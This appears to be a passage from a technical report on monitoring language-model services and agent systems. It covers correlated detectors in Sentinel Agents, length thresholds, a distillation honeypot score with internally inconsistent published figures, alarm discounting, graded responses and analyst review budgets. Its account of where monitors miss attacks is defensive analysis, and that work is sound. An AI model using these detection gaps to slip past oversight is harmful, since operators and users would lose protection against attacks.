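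A test by Gosmar and Dahl (2026), in *Sentinel Agents for Secure and Trustworthy Agentic AI in Multi-Agent Systems*, shows how far real detectors can be from independent. Their Sentinel monitors messages between agents that share a conversation. They ran four text patterns and a language model, Gemma 4 12B, on 500 synthetic attacks and 500 harmless messages:

| Rule for flagging a message | Attacks flagged | Harmless messages flagged | Likelihood ratio |
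|---|---|---|---|
| Text patterns alone | 130 | 50 | 2.6 |
| Gemma alone | 419 | 57 | 7.4 |
| Either one | 419 | 84 | 5.0 |
| Both | 130 | 23 | 5.7 |

If the two detectors had been independent, they would both have flagged about six harmless messages, and the likelihood ratio when both raised an alarm would have been about 19. They both flagged 23, probably because both reacted to harmless messages that quoted attacks or used the same phrases. An alarm from both was therefore weaker evidence than an alarm from Gemma alone.

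With a more cautious model, Qwen3 8B, agreement did raise the likelihood ratio, from about 20 to 33, although the second figure is based on three false alarms and the rule caught only 99 attacks.

### Message length in Sentinel Agents

The Sentinel also compares each message with the sender's earlier ones in the same conversation. This behavioural check looks for bursts of messages, repeated phrases and unusual length. It flags length only if the message is at least 20 words longer than the sender's mean and more than four standard deviations above it.

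Suppose a sender's messages average 12 words with a standard deviation of 3. Four standard deviations above the average is 24 words, but a message must also exceed the average by at least 20 words, so only a message of at least 32 words triggers the alarm. With the same average and a standard deviation of 10, the message would need more than 52 words. The average excludes the new message, so the message can't raise its own threshold as it can in Splunk's rule.

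The length alarm needs at least six earlier messages from the sender. The whole check abstains if there are fewer than two, unless it detects a burst. This avoids false alarms based on almost no history, but it also prevents the length alarm from catching an attack in an opening message.

Gosmar and Dahl tested the check on 100 synthetic conversations of 7 to 12 turns. It flagged 40 of the 50 attacks and 25 of the 50 harmless conversations, a likelihood ratio of only 1.6. All 25 false alarms came from conversations in which somebody had a legitimate reason to repeat a question. The other 25 harmless conversations were long but not repetitive.

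These results are for all three alarms combined, and the length alarm had few chances to go off in such short conversations. Gosmar and Dahl recommend passing the check's output to the language model or to the agent that enforces policy, because the check can't distinguish an honest repeated question from a probing one.

### The knowledge-honeypot score

Dai and Dong (2026), in *Let Them Steal*, use a session score against distillation. Once the score exceeds 0.6, the service adds a sentence about an obscure topic to its answers. A distiller's program that follows up on topics it finds there will spend its queries on knowledge of little use. With the settings in the paper and an expected attack of 500 queries, the score is the sum of four terms:

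- 0.20 for every query;
- 0.15 if the query has at least eight tokens;
- 0.15 if it contains a word such as "define", "explain" or "which";
- 0.0014 for each query so far in the session, up to 0.35.

In a short session, the score can exceed 0.6 only if the length, the keyword and the number of queries all contribute. Dai and Dong simulated 500 harmless sessions of 50 queries each and found no false triggers. But the highest possible score at the fiftieth query is 0.57, so no session could have caused a trigger, whatever the users had asked.

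They also simulated four kinds of heavy user, none of whom triggered the defence. The last column follows from the formula:

| Profile | Queries per session | 95th percentile of score | Highest possible score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical student | 50 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| Researcher | 50 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| Technical support | 80 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Exam preparation | 100 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

Only the last two profiles could have produced a false trigger. A student whose eightieth question is "Explain why beta blockers can be dangerous in asthma" would score 0.61 and cause one.

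Longer sessions are a bigger problem. From about the 179th query, any query of eight or more tokens exceeds the threshold even if it contains no keyword. Eight tokens is a short sentence, so nearly everything a person typed after that point would count as suspicious. A coding agent could reach that point in one long task.

Some of the published results don't fit the formula. Under the formula, no session should trigger before about the 72nd query, yet the paper reports detection at the fifth. The attackers' average score is 0.86, although the four terms can't add up to more than 0.85. The experiments may have used a different version of the score, so the reported gap between attackers and heavy users is hard to rely on.

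### Discounting frequent alarms

A score can also give less weight to alarms that go off often. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, tested this on the logs of a simulated company with 200 employees. The logs record logins, programs and data access, not language-model sessions. Each new alarm raises the risk attached to a person, device or program:

new risk = 1 − (1 − old risk) × (1 − weight)

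weight = alarm's score / (1 + times its rule goes off per day / 10)

An alarm with a score of 0.5 has a weight of 0.45 if its rule goes off once a day, but only 0.05 if it goes off 90 times a day. Canale found that, with at most ten false alarms a day, adding up the scores caught 2% of attacks, the risk formula without the strong discount caught 10%, and the version above caught 49%.

After a harness release, the daily counts of all four alarms would rise, and this discount would reduce their weight, including the weight of alarms from a real attack that day. In the simulation, once employees were installing 300 harmless new programs a day, the detection rate for attacks that used a new malicious program fell from 70% to 5%.

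The resulting score ranks cases but isn't a probability. Canale checked this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between forecasts and outcomes, where lower is better. The discounted risk scored 0.24, while a forecast of 50% for every case would score 0.25.

The simulation had about 35 attacks a day, far more than a real company of that size would face. On real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, the tested methods found the planted intrusion only once within the same limit on false alarms.

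### Responses to a middling score

A 1.4% chance of an attack is too low to justify closing an account, but the operator can still take cheaper steps. A step is worthwhile if the chance of an attack multiplied by the loss it would prevent is greater than its cost. Suppose an attack on the bookkeeper's agent would cost 1,000 euros. The costs and savings here are invented:

| Response | Cost per session | Loss prevented in an attack | Worthwhile above |
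|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a detailed log | almost nothing | none directly | any raised score |
| Ask the user to confirm the payment | 0.20 euros | 500 euros | 0.04% |
| Disable payments until someone checks | 2 euros | 800 euros | 0.25% |
| Review the session by hand | 10 euros | 900 euros | 1.1% |

Two independent alarms mean a chance of 1.4%, which would justify a manual review. With the releases in the earlier example, the same two alarms mean a chance of 0.31%, which justifies disabling payments but not a review. One alarm means a chance of 0.12%, which justifies only asking a question.

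Asking the user helps against prompt injection and poisoned memory, because the user is honest and may notice a wrong account number. It doesn't help if a thief is using the account, so the operator would have to contact the owner another way. At 1.4%, about 70 people would get a needless question for each attack, and some would probably start confirming without reading.

Restricting tools can leave most of the work unaffected. The bookkeeper's agent could still look up invoices while payments are off. SafeHarness responds to a high violation rate more mildly, letting the agent keep its tools but having a model check each call.

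OpenAI uses graded responses in a live service. According to its *Cybersecurity checks*, OpenAI may temporarily limit access to its most cyber-capable models when suspicious activity passes certain thresholds, and then review the activity. It expects this to affect a small portion of traffic and says the checks may occasionally flag legitimate security work. Because attacks are rare, most affected customers could still be honest.

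OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes an earlier arrangement for GPT-5.3-Codex that let affected accounts regain access by joining a programme for trusted users. OpenAI planned to replace most account-level checks with checks on single requests. A false alarm would then do less harm, but the new checks could miss evidence in the rest of the session.

Automatic responses are faster than human ones but stop fewer attacks. In Canale's simulation, automatic containment stopped 17 attacks after a median of 8.9 minutes and needed six human reviews a day. Two of the 16 automatic actions a day affected harmless activity. When a person reviewed every alert, the company stopped 32 attacks after a median of 28.7 minutes, with 76 reviews a day.

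### Working back from 200 reviews a day

Suppose an operator's analysts can review 200 cases a day. At ten minutes each, that is about 33 hours of work, enough for roughly five people. The reviews also have to cover the true alarms, so the highest false-positive rate the operator can afford is:

allowed f = (200 − true alarms per day) / harmless sessions per day

With one attack per 10,000 sessions and a detection rate of 60%, the allowed rate depends heavily on traffic:

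| Sessions per day | True alarms | Room for false alarms | Allowed false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 3 | 197 | 0.39% |
| 200,000 | 12 | 188 | 0.094% |
| 1,000,000 | 60 | 140 | 0.014% |
| 10,000,000 | 600 | none | none |

The rule that requires two independent alarms has a false-positive rate of 0.25%. At 50,000 sessions a day, it produces about 127 cases, which is few enough for the analysts to review, though only about two are attacks. At a million sessions a day, it produces more than 2,500 cases, almost 13 times as many as they can review.

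The operator could instead review the 200 highest-scoring sessions each day. This keeps the workload constant, but as the service grows, more harmless sessions can score higher than an attack and keep it out of the top 200. When Canale made the simulated company ten times as large, the share of attacks that one method found with at most ten false alarms a day fell from 62% to 32%. Grouping alerts by cause, as with edited startup files, would let the operator review a release that affects 10,000 sessions as one case instead of spending 50 days on it.

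A language model could do the first review, but it may dismiss real attacks. In Canale's tests, models closed about 90% of the false alarms but also left 31–44% of the detected attacks without any alert. A safer version sent the highest-risk alerts straight to analysts and let the model close others only when it was confident. The model dismissed none of the 25 attacks that depended on its decision in three simulated runs, but it dismissed four in three later runs.

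No published figures seem to exist for the precision of session alerts in a live language-model service, or for the number of alerts each analyst handles. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), a study of staff in security operations centres, offers only indirect evidence. One engineer called writing detection rules "time-consuming" and "labor-intensive", and several said the rules need careful tuning.

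An operator can measure its own precision by recording the outcome of each review. At 200 cases a day, it would have 6,000 outcomes after 30 days. If 1.4% were attacks, the estimate would be accurate to within about 0.3 percentage points, provided the analysts judged the cases correctly.

Missed attacks are much harder to count. If the analysts also reviewed 20 randomly chosen sessions a day, they would find an attack about once every 500 days. To estimate the detection rate, the operator would have to plant test attacks and count how many reach the analysts. The estimate would apply only to similar attacks.
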